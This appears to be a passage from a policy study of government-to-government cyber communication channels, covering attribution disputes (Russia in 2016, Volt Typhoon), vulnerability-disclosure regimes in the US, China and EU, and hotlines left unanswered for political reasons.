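On 31 October, eight days before the vote, the administration sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. NBC Philadelphia quotes a passage of the message provided by a senior official: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The message added that the United States would hold Russia to those standards. According to the committee, it also referred to information in the public accusation of 7 October and to the scanning of American states' election systems.

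The committee knows of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, but found substantive information in only three. The United States sent the opening message and then further technical details about the suspicious activity, so Russia could have sent at most one substantive reply. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. Its claim to be a victim might have been useful if it had supplied records for the Americans to check, but the committee does not mention any.

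Russia describes its answers more favourably. In December 2018 Nikolai Murashov, deputy head of its national centre for computer incidents, said his agency had analysed the American data and sent an "exhaustive answer" before Donald Trump took office, according to The Moscow Times (2018). He offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed. According to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*, he dated the first official American request about the DNC hack to 31 October, months after the break-in had become public.

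The Americans would have found even a thorough answer hard to believe. Murashov's centre belongs to the FSB, and the American message had arrived at the Ministry of Defence, which includes the military intelligence service. American prosecutors later charged 12 officers of that service with the hacking. The United States was therefore using the channel to ask the Russian state to investigate itself, and had already announced its own conclusion.

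Observers have judged the exchange mainly as a warning. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it set no clear limit and named no consequences, and that the Russian reply was non-committal. The Electrospaces post argues that the administration used the wrong channel, since the link was meant for technical information about intrusions that might look like an attack. A call between the foreign ministers would have suited a warning better. But a written message allowed more careful wording, and the presidential hotline probably seemed too dramatic.

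Rice gave the committee a more modest reason for using the line. Russian officials often complained that Washington did not raise such matters through official channels, and the message removed that excuse. She did not consider the message escalatory, and the administration thought it had already delivered the real warning in Hangzhou.

She also believed the warnings as a whole had some effect, because Russia seemed able to do more and decided not to, though she said she could not be completely sure. But Russia may never have intended to tamper with the voting, and the American states were strengthening their defences at the same time. Even if the warnings did deter Russia, the cyber line probably contributed little, because the message sent over it came last and mostly repeated what Russian leaders had already heard.

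The link worked as a means of communication. Each side sent four messages during a serious dispute, which is more than anyone has publicly documented for the OSCE's consultation procedure. But the link did not bring the two governments closer to agreeing on what had happened, and they still disagreed when their cyber talks ended in 2022.

### Volt Typhoon and China's answers

The United States and China have had a similar dispute since 2023, over an operation that could do much more physical damage. Volt Typhoon is Western investigators' name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that entered critical infrastructure networks in Guam and the mainland United States from mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft and the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand both published warnings on 24 May 2023. Microsoft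 judged, with only medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

A Chinese statement about intentions could in principle have helped here, because intentions are harder to establish from forensic evidence than identity. Instead, China denied that Volt Typhoon was Chinese. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and partner organisations published three reports in 2024 arguing that the group was an international ransomware gang and that American agencies and companies were blaming China to win bigger budgets and contracts. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) found that two of the three security companies cited in the second report said it had misrepresented their research.

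The third report, by the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (2024), accused the United States of running false-flag operations with a "stealth toolkit". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), said that American operators inserted text in Chinese and other languages into their tools to mislead investigators. Even if the United States can fake a Chinese attack, that does not show it faked this one. But the accusation is useful to China because outsiders know that false flags exist and cannot see either side's secret evidence.

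The intruders' behaviour fits the ransomware explanation poorly. A gang that wants a ransom eventually has to reveal itself, but Volt Typhoon stayed inside the US electric grid for 300 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that since late 2023 the group has stayed hidden by reaching its targets through short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices. It relied on these chains more heavily after American authorities disrupted one of its botnets in early 2024. It can build a new chain in less than two minutes, and its sessions last about four hours on average.

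Those times are a serious problem for any contact network. The chain would be long gone before a contact had to acknowledge even a UN test email, and its devices might belong to people in several countries who didn't know anyone was using them. The victim would also learn little from a takedown about who was behind the operation.

### The private exchange in Geneva

In December 2024, American and Chinese officials discussed the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a secret half-day meeting in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal reported the following April that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, had linked the intrusions to American military support for Taiwan. Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* notes that neither he nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. A former American official called the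 remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning, according to a Journal passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025).

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the report as "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025). The ministry said that it had repeatedly told the United States not to use cyber issues to interfere in China's internal affairs, and that any attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail. It had also complained to Washington about cyber cooperation between the American military and Taiwan. So both governments say that China raised Taiwan in talks about cyber operations, but they disagree about whether China was also acknowledging the intrusions.

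If the American account is right, the meeting produced more information than years of public accusations and denials. An innocent government is much less likely to hint that it has hacked another country's water and power systems than to deny it, so a hint should change beliefs where a denial would not. China may have had a reason to hint, since secret access to American infrastructure cannot deter Washington from helping Taiwan unless Washington knows about it. The exchange might then have reduced uncertainty about who was responsible while increasing tension between the two countries. But the evidence for this account is thin, because it comes from anonymous American officials describing remarks they found ambiguous.

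China and the United States have continued to accuse each other in public. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the US National Security Agency had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, which they said a Chinese state-sponsored group called "QTFY" had created and operated. China replied the next day that the American statement lacked evidence, as Feng (2026) reports in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A foreign ministry spokesperson also complained that the United States had never responded to the accusation about the time centre.

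He called for talks on an equal footing. The complaint resembles the American one about the Boyusec request. Each government says the other ignores its accusations, and each would have to expose intelligence sources to prove them. The disputes have not slowed since. On 4 December 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported that American officials believed intruders had used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

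### Leaving attribution out of the channel

One remedy is to limit the channel to facts that the receiver can act on without accepting blame. CERTs already do this when they report a server without naming a suspect, and this approach suits ordinary criminal cases.

A message that makes no accusation may also help when the receiving government is guilty. A government that has gone further than it intended can shut down the server and thank the sender without admitting anything. The victim learns little about who was responsible, but the attack stops. An accusation would make this harder, because stopping would then look like a confession.

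The objection is that in a crisis the victim's government mainly wants to know who is attacking it and why. A neutral request about a server in a power grid answers neither question, and the government receiving it will probably guess that it is under suspicion. Such a request would also have left out most of what Washington wanted to tell Moscow in 2016, and everything that made the reported remarks in Geneva important. The rule therefore seems reasonable for a technical channel, provided that governments can discuss responsibility somewhere else. Using one channel for both risks repeating the confusion of October 2016, when Washington delivered a political warning over a link meant for technical inquiries.

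### An international attribution body

The other remedy is to let outsiders judge the evidence. *Stateless Attribution*, a study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, proposed an international consortium to do this. According to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, the consortium would be independent of states and would draw its members from countries on different sides of geopolitical disputes, so that politics would be less likely to bias its findings.

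In terms of the earlier calculation, such a body could be valuable because, if competent and independent, it would clear innocent governments more often than guilty ones. Its findings could therefore help a wrongly accused government, which at present can offer little except its own word.

The main objection is that the panel would not see the best evidence. Governments that refuse to show an intercepted message to a rival are unlikely to show it to a panel that includes the rival's citizens. The panel would have to rely on forensic data from victims and security companies. Such data can often identify the machines and sometimes the operators, but it seldom proves who gave the orders. The RAND study compares the consortium with bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have agreed by treaty to admit them, but no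 state has agreed to let a cyber panel search its intelligence service's computers.

States would also have to accept the panel's findings. The Carnegie Endowment, in a joint volume with a Shanghai research institute, notes that China and the United States disagree even about how to settle disputes over attribution. Either government could reject an unwelcome finding by pointing to the nationality of the experts or of the companies that supplied the data. Securelist, the blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, suggests a more gradual approach, in which the international community makes technical attribution more transparent and accessible. More open evidence would let outside experts check an accusation without a new institution, but they still could not check evidence that governments keep secret.

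Finally, a panel would be slow. Even with its intelligence agencies, the US government took until October 2016 to publicly attribute intrusions that had been in the news since the summer. An international panel could still help governments decide later on sanctions or compensation, but it could not tell a minister on the first night of a crisis whether to believe a message from the other side.

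## Fear of revealing vulnerabilities

A government can be sure who attacked it and still keep quiet, because a report that helps defenders can also help attackers. In the power-company example, the intruder might have come in through an unknown flaw in the company's firewall, and describing the flaw would put other users of that firewall at risk. If the government also reports that engineers noticed data leaving the network at three every morning, the intruder can move the transfers to a busier hour.

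A flaw loses most of its danger once owners have installed the fix, but a method of detecting intruders can stay valuable for years because it may catch later intruders too. Senders can leave the method out of their reports, as CERTs do when they send only addresses and file fingerprints. Even then, an intruder who sees the address learns that somebody has noticed the server there.

Governments also keep software flaws secret because their own hackers want to use them. These flaws don't stay useful for long, according to *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study of China's vulnerability rules (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). Companies keep updating their products, so a spy agency needs a constant supply of new flaws.

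### Weighing the risks of a report

A simple inequality sets out the choice. A government should share a report when

B > L + K

- B is the expected harm that the report prevents. It equals the chance of further attacks through the flaw, times the damage they would do, times the share of that damage the recipient could avoid after a warning.
- L is the expected harm from a leak or misuse. One part is the chance that somebody exploits the flaw because of the report, times the extra damage. The other is the chance that intruders learn what the sender can detect, times the cost of losing sight of them.
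- K is the value of keeping the flaw for the sender's own operations. It is zero for a government that would never use the flaw.

Each government also has to decide whose harm to count in B. If it counts only damage at home, warning a rival is worth little unless an attack on the rival would spread back through shared suppliers, banks or software.

In this example, a government has found intruders using an unfixed flaw in a common firewall and is considering telling another country's CERT. The figures are illustrative, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

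| Term | Before a patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| B: harm prevented | 30% × 200 × 50% = 30 | 30% × 100 × 80% = 24 |
| L: exploitation of the flaw | 10% × 150 = 15 | 10% × 10 = 1 |
| L: loss of detection | 20% × 40 = 8 | 20% × 40 = 8 |
| K: value of keeping the flaw | 10 | 1 |
| L + K | 33 | 10 |
| Better choice | Keep quiet | Share |

Before the patch, the government would lose 33 and gain 30 by sharing the flaw, so it keeps quiet. If its spies had no use for the flaw, it would lose only 23 and would share.

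A patch makes a private warning somewhat less useful, because many owners will install the patch without one, but it reduces the risks of sending the warning much more. The maker has now announced the flaw, so a leak would reveal little more, and the spies can no longer rely on it. Only the risk of revealing what the sender can detect stays the same. If an intruder got in with a stolen password, there may be no flaw to patch, and waiting would not make the report any safer.

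The 10 per cent estimate of the chance that somebody exploits the flaw because of the report depends on how much the government trusts the recipient. With the other figures unchanged, the expected harm from sharing equals the expected benefit at 8 per cent. The government would therefore share with an ally if it put the chance at 5 per cent, but not with a rival if it put the chance at 10 per cent. Real officials don't have figures this precise. They may also lean towards silence, because their superiors are more likely to blame them for a leak than for a foreign attack that a warning could have stopped.

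### The American equities process

In the United States, agencies with competing interests ("equities") use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for espionage. The process dates from the Obama administration, but the government first published a charter on 15 November 2017. According to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), the charter names the agencies that take part and what they must consider.

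Those considerations correspond roughly to the terms of the inequality. Officials ask how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and what intelligence the United States would lose by disclosing it. The charter also allows intermediate choices, such as secretly telling allied governments about the flaw or distributing a defence without describing it.

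Intelligence agencies do not always prevail when the US government decides whether to disclose a vulnerability. A US official quoted by FCW said that the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure. Outsiders cannot easily check how often this happens, because the government keeps most individual decisions secret.

The table leaves out the risk that a flaw the government keeps will be stolen. The Washington Times (2017) notes that the charter appeared after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, which others then used in large attacks in the United States and abroad. A government should therefore subtract the expected harm from such a theft when it estimates K, which could make K negative if the flaw is dangerous enough.

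### China's two-day rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of network products, including hardware and software, to report any flaw in their products within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a law firm commentary by Duan and Xie, says that a maker can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a breach of the rules or the breach has severe consequences. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the two-day duty as current.

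The rule also says that people who find a flaw generally may not publish it before the maker has dealt with it, and that they may not give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the maker. A Chinese researcher who finds an unfixed flaw in a Japanese router can therefore tell the Japanese manufacturer but not Japan's national CERT.

Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and gives its partners access to the reports. Those partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. Cary and Del Rosso show that these organizations have access to the reports, but not that they use them for hacking.

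Evidence of use is more indirect:

- The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, for which it requires 151 partner companies to supply flaws. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership rules that the companies must supply at least 1,955 a year. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them.
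- Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the 2021 rule. It had less than a year of data.
- Leaked chats from the Chinese security firm i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the researcher Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

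USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by a US congressional commission, states more definitely that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the Chinese government. But none of this evidence links a particular flaw in a company's compulsory report to an intrusion.

A foreign CERT has reason to be cautious about sending CNCERT/CC a description of an unfixed flaw, because CNCERT/CC already passes flaws to a State Security office. Cary and Del Rosso say that CNCERT/CC has incident-response contracts with 31 countries, but they could not establish whether these contracts let it collect flaws from its partners.

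The rule may also have made information harder for defenders to get. CNCERT/CC's public database of flaws in industrial control systems listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had told the makers and they had issued patches, the database should have published those flaws after a delay. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not telling the makers. At least one foreign company told the researchers that it was reporting flaws in its own products but receiving no reports about them in return. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it is consistent with the fall in published flaws.

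### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known dispute over the rule concerned Log4j, a free program that many business systems and websites use to record their activity. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered that attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's computers. On 24 November 2021 he told the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation whose volunteers maintain Log4j. A computer scientist quoted by Asia Financial said the developers had a patch ready by 6 December, several days before the flaw became public.

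According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, China's industry ministry heard about the Log4j flaw from a third party on 9 December. Two weeks later, the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud and said it would reconsider in six months. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) attributes the suspension to Alibaba's failure to report the flaw promptly.

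If Alibaba had met the two-day deadline, the ministry would have known about the vulnerability by 26 November, ten days before the patch. It could then have prepared China's defenders, but any hackers with access to its reports could also have attacked systems before a patch was available.

It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule. Log4j was not its product, and in Duan and Xie's summary, only a product's maker has to report within two days, while outsiders are encouraged to. Alibaba may still have had a duty to report because it used Log4j in its own products, and Chambers applies the deadline to network operators too. Either way, other Chinese companies could see that telling the maker first was not enough to satisfy the ministry.

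### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has shared details of unfixed flaws with companies in other countries, including China, since 2008. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it usually sends security companies these details two weeks before it publishes a patch, so that they can prepare to block attacks. Recipients sign confidentiality agreements, and in 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech for leaking information from the programme.

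In July 2025 Microsoft suspected another leak, this time about a flaw in SharePoint, its software for storing and sharing documents. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a contest in May. According to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, Microsoft warned its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attacks also began on 7 July, one day before Microsoft published its patch. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Childs as saying the "likeliest scenario" was that somebody in the programme had used the information to create the attack.

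The timing supports him. Attackers often work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its patch, but these attacks began before the patch was released. The attackers might still have found the flaw independently or learned about it from the contest, and Microsoft did not name a culprit.

Microsoft's 8 July patch was incomplete, and the company did not fully fix the flaws until 21 July. By then attackers were exploiting them on a large scale, and they hijacked more than 400 servers in all. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China among the attackers. China denied involvement, according to Windows Central.

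Microsoft then stopped sending "proof-of-concept" code, which shows how to exploit a flaw, to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments, including China. These companies now receive only a general written description (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). The change followed Microsoft's investigation into the possible leak, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

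The change means a dishonest recipient must do more work before it can attack, but it also gives an honest recipient less help in building a defence. Chinese customers may therefore get weaker protection because their government insists on receiving the same information.

### The European reporting duty

The European Union introduced its own reporting duty on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act. It applies to makers of "products with digital elements" on the EU market, from software to connected devices. They must report a flaw if they learn that attackers are exploiting it, as well as any severe incident that affects a product's security.

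According to the European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers file everything through a single online platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the platform was live in September.

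The report first goes to the CSIRT of one EU country, usually where the maker has its main base. That team passes it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available, and ENISA receives it at the same time. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that the teams also share some of the information with the authorities that supervise product safety on the market.

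The European duty is narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. At least one attacker therefore already knows about any flaw that leaks, but a leak can still reveal it to many more.

Security experts objected to the plan in an open letter, R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (October 2023). They warned that dozens of agencies would have access to a live database of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals would want to steal. They argued that even a report without technical details could be dangerous, because a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw after learning that it exists. They wanted governments to receive reports only after a fix was available and to be banned from using them for surveillance or attack.

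Katie Moussouris, who helped develop the practice of paying researchers to report flaws, made a similar argument about the Chinese rule in 2021. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, she said the rule's biggest danger was that other countries would copy it and create an "unprecedented treasure trove of unpatched bugs" for their adversaries to steal.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 27 national teams each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why sharing a report with a group can be risky even when each team is reliable.

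The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but lets the first team to receive a report delay passing it on. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. A team can wait if the risk of sharing outweighs the benefit and handling labels would not reduce that risk enough, for example because the maker expects to have a patch soon. It can also withhold a report from a particular national team, or stop using the platform if the platform has a security problem. So even EU members, which share laws and institutions, have prepared for the possibility that another member's team is temporarily unsafe to tell. By early December 2026 the platform had been running for less than three months, too short a time to judge whether the experts' fears were justified.

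### Telling the maker first

Coordinated disclosure is a better-established way for security researchers to share an unfixed flaw. The finder tells the maker privately, and the two agree on when to publish. The maker checks the flaw and writes a fix. If several companies use the same faulty code, a CERT can help them release their fixes together. The companies tell the public what was wrong only after the fixes are released. The open letter recommended ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard for this process, as the basis for European reporting.

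This works because the maker needs the information more than anyone else and usually has no reason to attack its own customers. Its fix protects every country that uses the product, including the finder's. In the inequality, B is large and L is small, and the governments do not have to trust each other. Chen could help American volunteers repair Log4j without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Even China's 2021 rule allows finders to send undisclosed flaws to foreign makers.

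The OSCE's CBM 16 asks states to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and to share information about available remedies. A government can share remedies without revealing an unfixed flaw, so they are one of the safer things for rivals to discuss. Yet Pleil found that few states have a national policy on vulnerability disclosure.

Coordinated disclosure does not help if a government wants to keep the flaw secret, because the value of doing so (K) can still outweigh everything else. Disclosure is also less private when the maker has to tell its own government. A foreign researcher who reports a flaw to a Chinese router company should expect the industry ministry to learn of it within two days. If the sensitive part of an incident is how the victim detected it, there may be no maker to tell.

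### Faster discovery with AI

AI is making software flaws easier to find and exploit. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes how a Microsoft laboratory is extending its search for flaws from Windows to the core of Linux, an operating system that others maintain. Microsoft (2026) says in its annual security report that AI has shortened the cycle of attack and defence "from days to minutes". Microsoft sells security products, and the phrase is too general to use as a measurement, but the cycle is clearly getting shorter.

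A secret flaw is less valuable when others are likely to find it sooner. The earlier example left out the chance that other attackers would discover the firewall flaw independently before the maker fixed it. If that chance is 60 per cent, a leak makes a difference only in the other 40 per cent of cases, so the expected harm from exploitation falls from 15 to 6. The value of keeping the flaw might fall in the same proportion, from 10 to 4. With the detection cost still at 8, L + K is 18, which is below the benefit of 30, so the government should share.

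AI can also make each leak more harmful. If attackers can turn a report into a working attack within minutes and use it against thousands of targets, the extra damage from a leak might be 500 instead of 150. The expected harm from exploitation is then 10% × 40% × 500 = 20, which raises L + K to 32 and makes silence the better choice again. So AI does not always strengthen the case for sharing with another government, especially one that might misuse the report.

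Advances in AI strengthen the case for telling a software maker about a flaw quickly, because a government that keeps the flaw secret is more likely to see somebody else use it against its own networks. They also weaken the compromise Microsoft adopted in 2025, which was to share written descriptions of flaws instead of attack code. A description is safer only if turning it into attack code takes time, and AI can do more and more of that work.

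A patch also provides less protection than it used to. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the maker changed, and AI lets them do this faster. Many owners still take days or weeks to install the update. A government that waits for the patch before warning another state now has to send the warning almost immediately once the patch is released.

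## Distrust and channels closed for political reasons

A warning that is safe to send is still useless if nobody will accept it. In August 2022 China cancelled three sets of talks with the American military because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. One of the three dealt with dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, which were no less likely after her visit. This was a political suspension, in which a government closes or ignores a channel to protest about something the channel does not deal with.

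### Why a channel is easy to sacrifice

Suspending a channel does almost no immediate harm to the government that does it. A tariff hurts importers in the country that imposes it, and a naval deployment can lead to a clash, but cancelling a meeting takes only an announcement. The public notices the announcement, which is part of its purpose. In China Daily, a spokesman for China's defence ministry called the measures of August 2022 a "necessary warning". A government can also reverse the decision. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that by November 2022 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had met, and their governments said they would resume a range of the dialogues.

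Closing a channel does harm only if a crisis breaks out while it is closed. Suppose the chance of a crisis in any year is 5 per cent, and a working channel would prevent escalation in one crisis out of ten. Closing the channel for a year then adds 0.5 percentage points, or one in 200, to the chance of escalation. These figures are invented, but they show why an angry leader might accept the risk, since one in 200 feels small even if the escalation would be a war.

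Cutting a channel is a more effective protest if the other side values the channel. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* points out that Beijing chose to cut cooperation in fields that were important to the Biden administration. The United States has also cut contacts in protest. It suspended military exchanges after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, according to Kan's 2014 report for Congress, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. In February 2023 it called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China because a Chinese balloon, which it said was spying, had crossed U.S. territory.

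A channel can also fail while officially open. The other side may not answer, or the person who answers may have no authority to say anything.

### Calls that nobody answered

In April 1998 the United States and China announced a secure telephone line between their presidents. Bill Clinton used it that year to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts, Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, a history of such hotlines. A slow and insufficient American response made the crisis worse, according to USIP (2019), a peace institute funded by Congress.

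On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. In 1997 a Chinese naval officer had asked Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who was the American ambassador at the time of the collision, what he had been thinking during the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. Prueher had replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." By 2001 he had numbers for the foreign ministry and the army, but at first neither would answer or return his calls. The ministry took 12 hours to respond, and China held the plane's crew for 11 days.

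The American and Chinese militaries did not agree to set up a direct line until February 2008, so Herb Lin's recollection that China left a military hotline unanswered in 2001 cannot be quite right, though the American calls did fail. The Defense Telephone Link carried its first operational call in May 2008, about American relief flights after an earthquake in Sichuan. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, recalled, "No one answered. It just rang." The two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said at the time that he had not used the hotline, so somebody else must have made the unanswered call, perhaps on another line.

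The best-known recent refusal came after the Chinese balloon incident. On 4 February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down the balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

Some Chinese scholars describe this silence as a policy. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University, who writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". Chinese leaders also suspect that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to operate closer to China, because they could use it to defuse any accident. If they are right, answering calls in a crisis would reward the operations that caused it.

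China did take a call when it feared an attack. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officers worried that President Trump might start a conflict before the election. On 30 October, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, assured his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, that the United States would not attack. He called again on 8 January 2021, according to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. Freeman and McFarland give some of the credit to unofficial meetings, through which the Pentagon had learned of China's fears.

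The Jamestown Foundation infers that when Beijing does not answer, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. An American commander would be unwise to rely on this inference, because the leaders might also stay silent while they argue about what to say.

The public record probably makes the lines look less useful than they are. Ruhl (2024) notes in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that governments keep most crisis communications secret. American officials complained about Wei's refusal within a week, but Milley's successful calls became public only months later.

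### Answered by someone without authority

David Sedney, who negotiated the military line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen."

Under the procedure, one capital requests a joint call and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, although senior officials are free to talk immediately. Freeman and McFarland explain that decisions in the Chinese system come from the top, and that a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Even the defence minister may be unable to settle anything. In 2024 the minister, Dong Jun, was not a member of the Central Military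 Commission, which commands the armed forces.

China's lines with India avoid this problem. At least six of them connect battalion and brigade commanders along the disputed border, without the 48-hour wait. These commanders can see what is happening and order their own soldiers to stop. A call about an intruder in a foreign power grid would be harder to delegate, because few officials would know whether their own government was running the operation.

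A text line might help with the delay. Freeman and McFarland describe Ruhl's proposal for one that would let the recipient confirm receipt without formally replying. A junior official could send the confirmation without committing the government, and the sender would know the message had arrived. But a government that wants its silence noticed could withhold the confirmation too.

### The suspensions of 2014 and 2022

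The US–China cyber working group was about a year old when American prosecutors announced charges against five Chinese military officers on 19 May 2014. These were the Justice Department's first charges against state-sponsored hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers*. China suspended the group at once. *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, blamed an American "lack of sincerity" about solving cyber problems through dialogue. The State Department planned to ask China to resume the group at annual talks that July, according to Pennington's *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014), but the group stayed closed.

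The suspension was only partly political, because the dispute was about hacking, the group's own subject. China closed the one channel that the charges had made embarrassing but kept up military contacts that it valued. That summer, its navy joined RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise based in Hawaii, for the first time.

China's suspensions of August 2022 were much broader. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures. China cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, illegal immigrants, transnational crime and legal assistance in criminal cases. An American request for a hacker's server records would normally go through legal assistance or police cooperation. The suspensions, a protest about Taiwan, could therefore have delayed an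 ordinary cybercrime case, even though the list does not mention computers.

The telephone lines were not among the exchanges China suspended over Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, yet Austin and Milley could not reach their Chinese counterparts during the visit. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes the military line as dormant but not formally suspended. The 2015 cyber dialogue had also lapsed without a formal suspension.

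### Ransomware talks with Russia

Biden and Vladimir Putin set up a group of experts on ransomware in June 2021, after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The United States used this group to give Russia information about attackers, including some who had struck critical infrastructure. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, said it had arrested 14 people accused of working for the ransomware gang REvil. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that the FSB said it made the arrests in response to a request from American officials. According to The White House (2022), one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial attack.

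These arrests were a much better result than the United States got from its request to China about Boyusec. But many experts thought Moscow was trying to ease tension over the 100,000 troops it had stationed near Ukraine. The American official who briefed reporters saw no connection but would not speak for the Kremlin's motives. If the experts were right, Russia was cooperating for political reasons, much as other governments suspend a channel for political reasons, and its help would last only as long as it expected something in return.

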